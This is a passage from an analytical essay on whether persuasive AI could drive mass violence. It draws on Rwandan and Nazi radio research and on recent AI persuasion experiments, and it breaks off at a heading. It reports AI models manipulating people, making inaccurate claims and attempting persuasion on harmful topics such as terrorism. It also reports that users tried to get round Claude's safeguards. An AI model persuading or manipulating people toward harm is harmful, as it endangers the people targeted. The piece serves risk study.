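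Governments can also raise technical barriers. Amodei complained in January that no federal rule required companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. The United States has since imposed new rules on such orders, according to a report in *Science* on the Homeland Security Newswire list. Esvelt estimated that secure screening everywhere could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. A reduction of that size across the example's 300,000 people would return the figure of 2.73 to its starting point of about 0.03. The American rules alone would presumably achieve less, because buyers could try suppliers in other countries.

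In October Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), the company's filing says its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want such weapons. This adds little evidence, because it goes no further than the system cards and companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing.

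Anthropic's disclosure in September is more informative about who is using the technology. The company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). These were trained people, not the unskilled loners of Amodei's argument, though a company may find it easier to recognise dangerous work when an expert is doing it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson collected reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, had seen no case that would have been impossible without AI, but thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Esvelt saw no evidence of an imminent attack.

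Wain-Hobson finds it suspicious that the users in all five biological cases tried to hide who they were and get round the model's safeguards. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding. Anthropic saw the users' requests, which are good evidence of ability, but it could not tell from those alone whether any of the users wanted to kill anybody.

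## Whether persuasion is what brings people into mass violence

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda and those who joined them killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. The organisers mainly needed people, not laboratories or rare materials, and Rwandan courts later prosecuted about half a million people for violent crimes. The organisers also had a popular radio station whose presenters called for the killing. The genocide is therefore a good test of whether people join mass violence because of persuasion or because of war, orders, fear and friends.

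Most of the victims were Tutsi, who made up about a tenth of the population. A Tutsi-led rebel army had invaded in October 1990, and a peace agreement was already failing when somebody shot down the Hutu president's plane on 6 April 1994. Within days, extremists with close ties to the station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), took over the government. RTLM had been on the air since July 1993 and had won a large audience with popular music, phone-ins and gossip. Its presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, described killing them as self-defence and made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

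### Using Rwanda's hills to measure the effect of radio

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages with better and worse RTLM reception. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have proved little, because people who already hated Tutsi were presumably keener to listen. He used topographic maps and radio engineers' software to predict reception in squares of 90 metres, then worked out what share of each village could receive the station. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to block the signal, and they showed no significant relation to the other village characteristics he could check.

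He measured participation by the number of people whom community courts, called gacaca, prosecuted in each village. About 77,000 faced charges as organisers, leaders or members of organised groups, mostly local militias. Another 432,000 faced charges for violence outside such groups. His sample covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

He estimates that a village with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than a village with none. He attributes the prosecution of about 51,000 people nationwide, 9.9 per cent of the total, to the broadcasts. The estimated share was much larger for militia participation (29 per cent) than for participation by other civilians (6.5 per cent).

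Spillover between villages accounts for about 16,000 of the 22,000 additional militia members. More people in a village joined militia violence when more people in the surrounding villages could hear RTLM, whether or not the village had reception itself. The effect disappeared beyond ten kilometres, and Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover among other civilians. He quotes a killer who remembered the enthusiasm of attackers arriving from neighbouring hills as "the toughest pressure the organization put on us".

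Two checks make it less likely that something other than the broadcasts explains the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no significant effect on prosecutions, so radio reception alone was not enough. Prosecutions might also reflect how many witnesses survived, so Yanagizawa-Drott used a later survey in which women reported how many of their children had died. More had died where RTLM reception was better, mainly sons, which fits with the killers being known to have singled out males.

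A tenth is a modest share, partly because few people could receive the station. Only about one Rwandan in five lived where the signal was strong enough, so the figure says as much about RTLM's reach as about its effect on those it reached. In absolute terms the estimate is enormous. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, the broadcasts caused about 50,000 of them, far above the thousands in OpenAI's 2025 threshold. The true share could be higher, because militias probably did most of the killing. If they did two thirds of it, and the additional members killed as many people as the others, the share of deaths due to radio would be

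(2/3 × 29%) + (1/3 × 6.5%) ≈ 21.5%

It could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that nobody would have replaced RTLM if it had gone silent. Politicians might have used the state station more aggressively or sent more organisers into the villages. Nobody tested this. The commander of the United Nations force asked other governments to jam the station, but American officials decided against it after estimating that it would cost about $4 million.

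### What perpetrators said about the radio

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus argues that the radio station RTLM had marginal and conditional effects. He rejects many writers' description of it as a weapon that turned listeners into killers. His evidence concerns where people could hear the station, when the killing began and how perpetrators explained what they had done.

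The killing took place across Rwanda, but RTLM's radio signal covered only part of the country. Straus compared the dates when violence began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes with four possible maps of the signal. None clearly fitted. The best match was based on testimony from the trial of RTLM's founders. It covered mainly areas where killing began early, but killing began just as early in many areas outside it. That map may understate the signal's reach, because the witness described the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, as weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, while Yanagizawa-Drott's technical data list the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts.

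The timing of the worst broadcasts also counts against a dominant role for radio. Straus found that the language became most violent from the middle of May, when most of the victims were already dead. His evidence on timing is thin, because only four of the 34 broadcasts he analysed from surviving transcripts definitely date from the first month, when most of the killing took place. The tribunal listed about ten cases in which presenters named people or places and an attack followed. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a small part of the total.

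He therefore relies heavily on a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random from 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, 85 per cent said no. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said somebody had approached them in person, usually an official, a prominent local figure or a group of violent men. Recruiters went from house to house and through markets and bars. The perpetrators' reasons for taking part included fear of other Hutu, fear of the rebels, obedience, revenge and the chance to loot. Convicts have an interest in blaming somebody else, but they could also have blamed the radio, and few did.

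The 15 per cent who said yes had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus can't tell whether radio made them more violent or whether the most violent men were the most likely to listen and agree.

### How far the two accounts conflict

A man whose neighbour recruited him could truthfully deny that radio led him to kill, even if the neighbour had acted because of a broadcast. This would reconcile much of Straus's survey with the spillover that Yanagizawa-Drott measured. On both accounts, RTLM influenced a fairly small number of committed men, who then recruited many others face to face. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews to support this interpretation.

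They also answer different questions. Every village in Yanagizawa-Drott's sample experienced the same war under the same government, so his comparison can't show what the broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* made this point about an early version of his paper, arguing that a comparison of reception can't disprove Straus's main claim that radio mattered only in a context of wider violence. The comparison also can't measure the effect of anything that affected all villages equally, such as decades of school lessons in ethnic stereotypes. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after the terrain study, Straus still called the effects of radio marginal.

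Some researchers doubt that the terrain study measured listening at all. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that people could carry radios to the fields, listen in bars or visit a neighbour who lived higher up. The 1991 census found radios in 34 per cent of households, well above the share of people with predicted reception. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell others what he heard. If people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing those villages with ones that had good reception would tend to understate the effect of radio. The error would be more serious if it were systematic, for instance because families chose between hillsides and valleys for reasons connected to the terrain. Danning, who then worked for a free-speech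 organisation, suggests this possibility but doesn't show that it happened.

He also tested whether radio reception helps to predict where people took part. He estimated the model on three quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this with many random divisions of the data. Given two random villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time, and 64.5 per cent of the time when reception was left out. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact estimate of a tenth, but it is weak evidence that radio had no effect. Only about a tenth of the median village had reception, so even a real effect would have changed the order of few pairs. The test also appears to have used each village's own reception, whereas most of the militia effect came from reception in the villages around it.

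Danning also reports an apparently contradictory finding by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing. She found more killing where communities were less cohesive. But comparing communes discards the differences between neighbouring villages that made the terrain study close to an experiment. In an earlier study, she found that killing began sooner in communes with better coverage, which is hard to reconcile with Straus's conclusion about timing.

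Research on recruitment in Rwanda suggests that friends, relatives and neighbours mattered more than messages from strangers. Lee Ann Fujii found that people's responses to the genocide depended mainly on social ties formed through visiting, gossip, shared beer and compulsory communal work. In one small area, Omar McDoom found that participants tended to live in households and neighbourhoods with many other participants, which he attributed mainly to peer pressure. The militants elsewhere also recruited heavily among their own kin. But the Rwandan findings don't completely separate the effect of personal ties from that of broadcasts, because neighbours who socialise together also receive the same radio signal. Charles Mironko interviewed 100 perpetrators and found that many had not listened to the radio station RTLM but had often heard its messages from people they knew.

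### Beliefs, signals and orders

A broadcast can increase the number of attackers without making anyone hate the victims more. RTLM's presenters could have influenced listeners in three ways, with very different implications for persuasion.

| Mechanism | What the listener comes to think | Example from RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Changing beliefs | These people are dangerous, or deserve to die | Presenters claimed that Tutsi were conspiring to rule over Hutu |
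| Signalling that others will act | Others will join in, and nobody will punish us | Presenters made it clear that killers would not be held to account |
| Conveying orders | The authorities want me to do this | Presenters named people and places to attack |

Only changing beliefs is persuasion in the narrow sense of winning somebody over. The false claims about a Tutsi conspiracy were also manipulation.

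We can't tell from the number of attackers whether a broadcast changed their minds or acted as a signal. Suppose that each of ten men will join an attack once enough others have joined. One will attack alone, two need two companions each, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. At first, only the man who needs no companions attacks. Then a broadcast makes one of the men who needed two companions willing to go with only one. He joins, then the other man who needed two, then each of the rest in turn, so the broadcast has added nine attackers by changing one mind.

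If the presenter instead convinced everybody that two others were already on their way, all ten would also join, without anyone changing their opinion of the victims or of killing. Similarly, the officers in the coups Singh studied joined the side they expected to win.

The Rwandan data show signs of such a chain reaction. Militia participation did not rise with radio reception when few people in a village could listen, but it rose sharply once a large share could. Yanagizawa-Drott considers this consistent with people reinforcing one another, although the estimates are imprecise. An earlier version, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), modelled radio partly as a way for people to coordinate, separate from its content's effect on each listener. The comparison with Radio Rwanda shows that RTLM's content mattered, but that content combined hatred, reassurance and instructions.

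The interviews suggest that signals and orders explain much of the participation. Perpetrators who said radio had incited them told Straus that it conveyed what the authorities intended and repeated what officials were saying in person. They also said it taught them to see Tutsi as the enemy, so changed beliefs played some part. Many of those who said radio had not moved them thought the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. But people are poor judges of slow changes in their own opinions. Li (2004) argues that RTLM's presenters built a relationship with their audience and drew on the everyday habit of listening. A perpetrator might not think to mention that kind of influence years later.

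More skilful persuasion would have helped the organisers most in changing beliefs. It would have helped less with signals, which depend on credibility, or with orders, which depend on authority. RTLM had credibility because listeners could see that the government and army supported it. Presenters also told Hutu to kill or be killed, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the new government. Listeners who obeyed out of fear were responding to coercion, and the same words would have had little effect coming from a stranger without armed men behind him.

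### Radio and speeches in Nazi Germany

Germany is a rare case where control of the same medium changed suddenly. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse access to radio. Between 1930 and early 1933, when political news on the radio was slanted against the Nazis, access to it significantly reduced their share of the vote. The Nazis took control of broadcasting in 1933, and in an earlier version of the study, Adena and colleagues report that one month of this control was enough to cancel the negative effect completely. Much else changed that month, including who controlled the police, but nationwide events affected places with and without good access to radio, so they can't easily explain why the gap closed.

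After the Nazis established their dictatorship, radio helped them enrol new party members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Denouncing a neighbour is easier than killing one, because the state carries out the violence. But it is still a form of cooperation that persecutors need, and it is more direct evidence about harm than a vote.

Hitler's speeches had much less effect than his reputation as an orator would suggest. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) collected data on his appearances between 1927 and 1933 to estimate whether the Nazi vote grew faster in areas where he had spoken than in comparable areas where he had not. They found that the speeches had a "negligible impact on the Nazis’ electoral fortunes", according to their abstract as quoted in The Forward's *How Much Did Hitler’s Speeches Really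 Help The Nazis?*. In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert works, the researchers say that his charisma mattered less than economic and political conditions. Their method could miss part of his influence, because people who never saw him could read or hear about his speeches, and a comparison between areas would not detect an effect shared by the whole country.

The one exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short, intense and one-sided campaign. Radio also helped the Nazis once they controlled it and their opponents could no longer answer on air. RTLM competed with the rebels' own station and foreign broadcasters, but few people in the countryside could read the independent newspapers. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points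 higher. He thinks literacy gave people access to less extreme sources, but schooling may also have made them more critical of what they heard, and his data cannot separate the two explanations. In each of these cases, propaganda worked best where the audience heard little from the other side, which suggests that control of the medium can matter more than the speaker's skill.

Listeners' existing beliefs mattered at least as much. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong. Where anti-Semitism had been weak, the broadcasts made people less inclined to support anti-Semitic policies or take part in anti-Semitic acts. Danning cites similar results from other countries, including a study in which faster internet access increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. He also cites a review by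 Hugo Mercier, who concludes that propaganda is generally much less effective than policymakers assume.

The German pattern suggests that propaganda multiplies the willingness people already have, much more than it wins over the same small share of any audience, because the message worked best where people were already sympathetic and repelled others. If that holds for violence, propaganda aimed at everybody would add few attackers in a population with little existing hatred, while propaganda aimed at people already inclined to violence could add many more. An average across the whole audience would hide this difference. If all towns started with the same number of denunciations, a message that raised them by ten per cent in half the towns and lowered them by ten per cent in the others would appear to have no effect.

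### Broadcasts that urged fighters to go home

Radio can also draw people out of an armed group. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) began as a rebel group in Uganda, spread into neighbouring countries and abducted many of its fighters as children. Radio stations in the region broadcast messages that, according to Ross's *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, encouraged fighters to surrender, return to their communities and accept an amnesty.

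Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, collected data on these broadcasts and divided the region into grid cells. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used the fact that terrain blocked the signal in some places but not others. They also followed each cell over time as the broadcasts changed, which removes fixed differences between cells. More exposure to the messages increased defections and reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces.

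This is some of the best evidence that a broadcast can change what armed people do, even at great risk to themselves. It is weaker evidence that a broadcast could persuade people to join. A fighter abducted by the LRA may have wanted to leave for years and lacked only a reason to think he would be safe. Telling him about an amnesty changes what he expects to happen if he leaves, and he needn't change his mind about the war. A recruiter for mass killing usually has to get people to act against their own interest, and often against their conscience.

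Money also influenced the fighters' decisions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the broadcasts had more effect when cotton prices were high and less when peanut prices were high. Armand and his co-authors could not establish exactly why, but the pattern suggests that fighters weighed the message against what they could earn or take.

The fall in deaths also bears on whether willing people are scarce. An earlier version of *The Reach of Radio* attributes the fall to the defections, which implies that the LRA could not easily replace the fighters it lost. So manpower limited the killing by this group. The remaining fighters looted more to survive, so losing people changed how the LRA operated but did not end the group.

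## Whether more persuasive AI changes costly behaviour

Unlike a radio presenter, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections for as long as that person keeps typing. Several large experiments show that such conversations change opinions and small actions. None asked participants to do anything dangerous or criminal, because that would be unethical. The dispute is over how far results on petitions and one-pound donations apply to acts for which someone could be imprisoned or killed.

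### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

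The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead |
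|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was too small to distinguish from chance.

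The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to roughly their speed and length. Without those limits, it produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the quantity of material, and this advantage may not carry over to speech. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI on the telephone would lose much of its speed advantage.

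In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond opinions, though giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity is a very easy sacrifice to make.

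Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A recruit who has to prepare for months would probably need repeated contact. An AI could supply that cheaply, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations preserve the effect or add to it.

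### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why quantity matters. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to persuade. Extra training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than one percentage point, which is surprising given public concern about personalised manipulation.

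Telling models to use information also made them less accurate. In fact-checks, 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate when it had this instruction, against 78 per cent when it had others. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16 per cent for the average condition.

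The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But in the contests with experts, whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A recruiter could therefore use an inaccurate model with little risk that its errors would give it away.

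### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

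But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. Concentrating on facts about the issue, one of the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The AI's lead over the debaters is therefore weak evidence about how well it would recruit.

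Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. This resembles the finding that Nazi radio worked best in the parts of Germany where anti-Semitism was already strong. An AI recruiter might therefore have most success with people like those in Jenkins's pool, who approve of violence but almost never act on it.

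The one test of sustained effort in these experiments gave a weak result. Participants could raise money for the petition's sponsor by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and a conversation with the AI added 2.3 clicks on average. Excluding one of the eight petitions made the effect statistically insignificant. The result is consistent with persuasion weakening as actions become more demanding, but a single tedious task cannot establish this. Hackenburg and colleagues describe all the actions they measured as relatively undemanding.

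### Whether manipulative tactics work better

These experiments mostly measured persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which has set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, tested whether manipulative tactics in particular made a difference. In March 2026 they reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics towards a hidden goal. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

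Participants gave their opinion before and after talking to the AI or reading the cards, then made two decisions that appeared to have consequences. One was a commitment in principle, such as asking to see an adviser, and the other involved their bonus for taking part. The table shows where talking to the AI had a significantly greater effect than reading the cards.

| Subject | Beliefs | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
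|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Greater | Greater (signing a petition) | No difference (donating) |
| Finance | Greater | No difference (seeing an adviser) | Greater (investing the bonus) |
| Health | Mixed | No difference (seeing an adviser) | No difference (paying for a trial of a supplement) |

The AI changed what people did with their money only in finance, where they had a chance to double it. When people had to give money up, by donating or paying for a trial, the AI did no better than a few cards. This result looks less impressive than the Save the Children result partly because the comparison was stricter. The cards were also meant to persuade, whereas the control group in the Save the Children experiment had a conversation about something else.

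A count of manipulative tactics is a poor measure of a model's influence, because how often the tested model used them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8 per cent when it was not, yet it was about equally successful in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

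Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. All three of Hackenburg's studies used British participants or people recruited in Britain's online survey market, so their percentages may not hold where armed groups do most of their recruiting.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool about things that matter to them. They compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether to trust its source, so they tend to reject unwelcome messages. In his view, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already think. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion about election campaigns in 2018. Their best estimate, based on 49 field experiments, is that campaign contact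 and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

Both works are about human persuaders and predate today's chatbots. The AI results are a problem for a strong version of Mercier's view. In the contests with experts, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. People evidently accept unwelcome conclusions when given enough arguments. But being wrong about a policy in an online survey has no consequences for a participant, and Mercier would expect much more resistance if a stranger urged someone to commit murder.

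Kalla and Broockman's result is easier to reconcile with the experiments, because a leaflet or a brief call gets far less attention than a 14-minute conversation. They also found that early contact could have an effect that disappeared before election day, much as most of the AI's effect disappeared within ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would sit through long, demanding political discussions with an AI unless they were paid. If they are right, the average effect in ordinary life could be close to zero even though the effect of a completed conversation is large.

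The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes real-world evidence as limited. It suggests that real-world complications could limit the risk, but that the risk could rise sharply as developers train models for influence and people come to depend on them. Labels that identify AI content haven't reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anybody else. The report came out in February, before the contests with experts. The shortage of field evidence is only a weak reason to think the effects are small, because ethical concerns prevent researchers from running many realistic tests.

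### Whether a few susceptible people would be enough

A catastrophe might not require any change in the average person. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, argue that even a small success rate on subjects such as terrorism could do serious harm. Suppose that an AI persuades one person in 100,000 to take part in an attack. In 10 million conversations it would recruit

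10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 people

No opinion poll would register this, and even an experiment with 77,000 participants would have only a slightly better than even chance of including one recruit. To rule out a rate this high with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 conversations without a single success, since

0.99999^300,000 ≈ 5 per cent

The sceptics' averages therefore cannot refute the argument, but the experiments cannot support it either. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and at one in 100 million the same campaign would have only a 10 per cent chance of recruiting even one person.

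Average effects are a poor guide to extreme cases. For example, people's inclination to violence might follow a bell curve, with only the most inclined person in 100,000 acting on it. A message that moved everybody towards violence by 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift, would then nearly double the number who act, adding about 90 people in every 10 million. If the message moved everybody except the people near that extreme, the average effect would be practically the same, but nobody new would act. Nobody has data that could distinguish these two cases for violence.

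The 10 million conversations would also be hard to obtain. At 14 minutes each, they would take more than 2.3 million hours. If 1.4 per cent of strangers agreed to talk, the rate at which employees click on simulated phishing emails, the recruiter would have to approach more than 700 million people. A conversation takes far more commitment than a click, so the true number could be much higher. Messaging platforms also use identity checks to block many automated accounts. A recruiter could save effort by searching extremist forums, where the success rate would presumably be higher, but those are obvious places for the police to look.

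Contacting so many people would also attract attention. If one in 1,000 of the 10 million people approached reported it, the campaign would generate 10,000 reports, or 100 for every recruit. This is a serious obstacle for a group that wants to assemble its recruits, since any of them could be an undercover agent, but a weaker one for a campaign that only urges strangers to act alone. Closing the campaign's accounts would not identify the people it had already convinced, and an attacker who never met the organisers couldn't betray them.

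Even 100 people willing to carry out attacks would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. If each carried out one attack, at Jenkins's average of five deaths per attack, they would kill about 500 people, well short of thousands. The toll could be higher if technical help made them more capable or if many of them acted together.

The argument also depends on any susceptible person being useful, which is true for a campaign that needs volunteers but not for one that needs a particular gatekeeper. If an attacker had to recruit one of Esvelt's 30,000 skilled scientists, and persuaded them at the same rate of one in 100,000, approaching all of them would produce 0.3 recruits on average. Such an attacker needs a high success rate with the people available, as did the AI agent that failed to win over an open-source maintainer in the incident disclosed in August 2026. The experiments that measure average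 effects are more relevant to these cases, although none has tested a request that would put somebody's job or other people's lives at risk.

### Whether models will attempt it

A recruiter who wanted to hold these conversations through a commercial chatbot would need one that did not refuse. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models try to persuade simulated users to believe or do harmful things, whether or not the attempt works. A message counted as an attempt if it apparently aimed to shape the user's beliefs or intentions. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to mass murder and torture. An AI classified the messages and agreed with human reviewers 84 per cent of the time.

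Many models complied with requests to persuade people on harmful topics. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful ones, though it refused every request to help directly with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it better to refuse help with harmful acts than to refuse to persuade people to commit them.

The newest results, from February 2026, differ widely between companies. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That fell to about 25 per cent with a setting that made Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash also attempted it much less often. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence of how much safeguards can vary than of how any current product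 behaves.

In its own tests, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues consider this finding falsely reassuring. The average odds of a change in belief were roughly double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the tests had too few participants to establish whether the increase was real.

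Refusals by the leading commercial models would not stop someone from using a different model. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and used another AI to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A group with modest resources could have a fairly persuasive model that no company monitored, and the group's main difficulty would be finding people willing to talk to the model.

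## What AI developers and regulators have assumed

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed how persuasive its models were before releasing them. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion alongside cyber attacks, weapons and autonomy. Its top persuasion rating, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. No experiment has shown anything close to that. In the petition experiments, signing rose mainly among people who already agreed.

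The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left persuasion out. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document describing how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This treats persuasion as ordinary misuse that the company can deal with as it happens.

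### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold, such as thousands of deaths.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker.
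- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but it does not specify which ones. Which criteria they fail depends on whether persuasion is the harm itself or a step toward another harm.

| Criterion | Persuasion as a harm in itself | Persuasion as a step in an attack |
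|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Partly, since changed opinions kill nobody until people act on them | Yes, if the attacker needs an accomplice or a gatekeeper |
| Measurable | Partly, through experiments on opinions and small actions | Poorly, since nobody can ethically ask participants to help with a massacre |
| Severe | Doubtful at OpenAI's threshold | Yes, if the attack is |
| Net new | Probably, for a small group | Sometimes, depending on what else the attacker could have tried |
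| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither | Yes, if the attack kills people |

OpenAI's definition of "net new" takes account of the attacker and the cost, so whether AI persuasion is net new depends on who uses it. The 10 million conversations in the earlier recruitment example would keep about 1,300 people busy full time for a year. A government could have hired that many people in 2021, but a small group could not have. Persuading a single gatekeeper is less clearly new, because one patient person could always attempt it, as Jia Tan did with the maintainer of XZ Utils.

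The difficulty of measuring persuasion is probably the best reason for leaving it out. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a weapons or cyber attack.

But OpenAI has a separate list, its Research Categories, for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, even though it considers access to fissile material a significant barrier and says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The list is for capabilities that could "cause or contribute to severe harm", and persuasion fits that description when it is a step in an attack. Difficulty of measurement therefore explains why OpenAI doesn't track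 persuasion, but not why it also left persuasion out of the Research Categories.

### What the critics objected to

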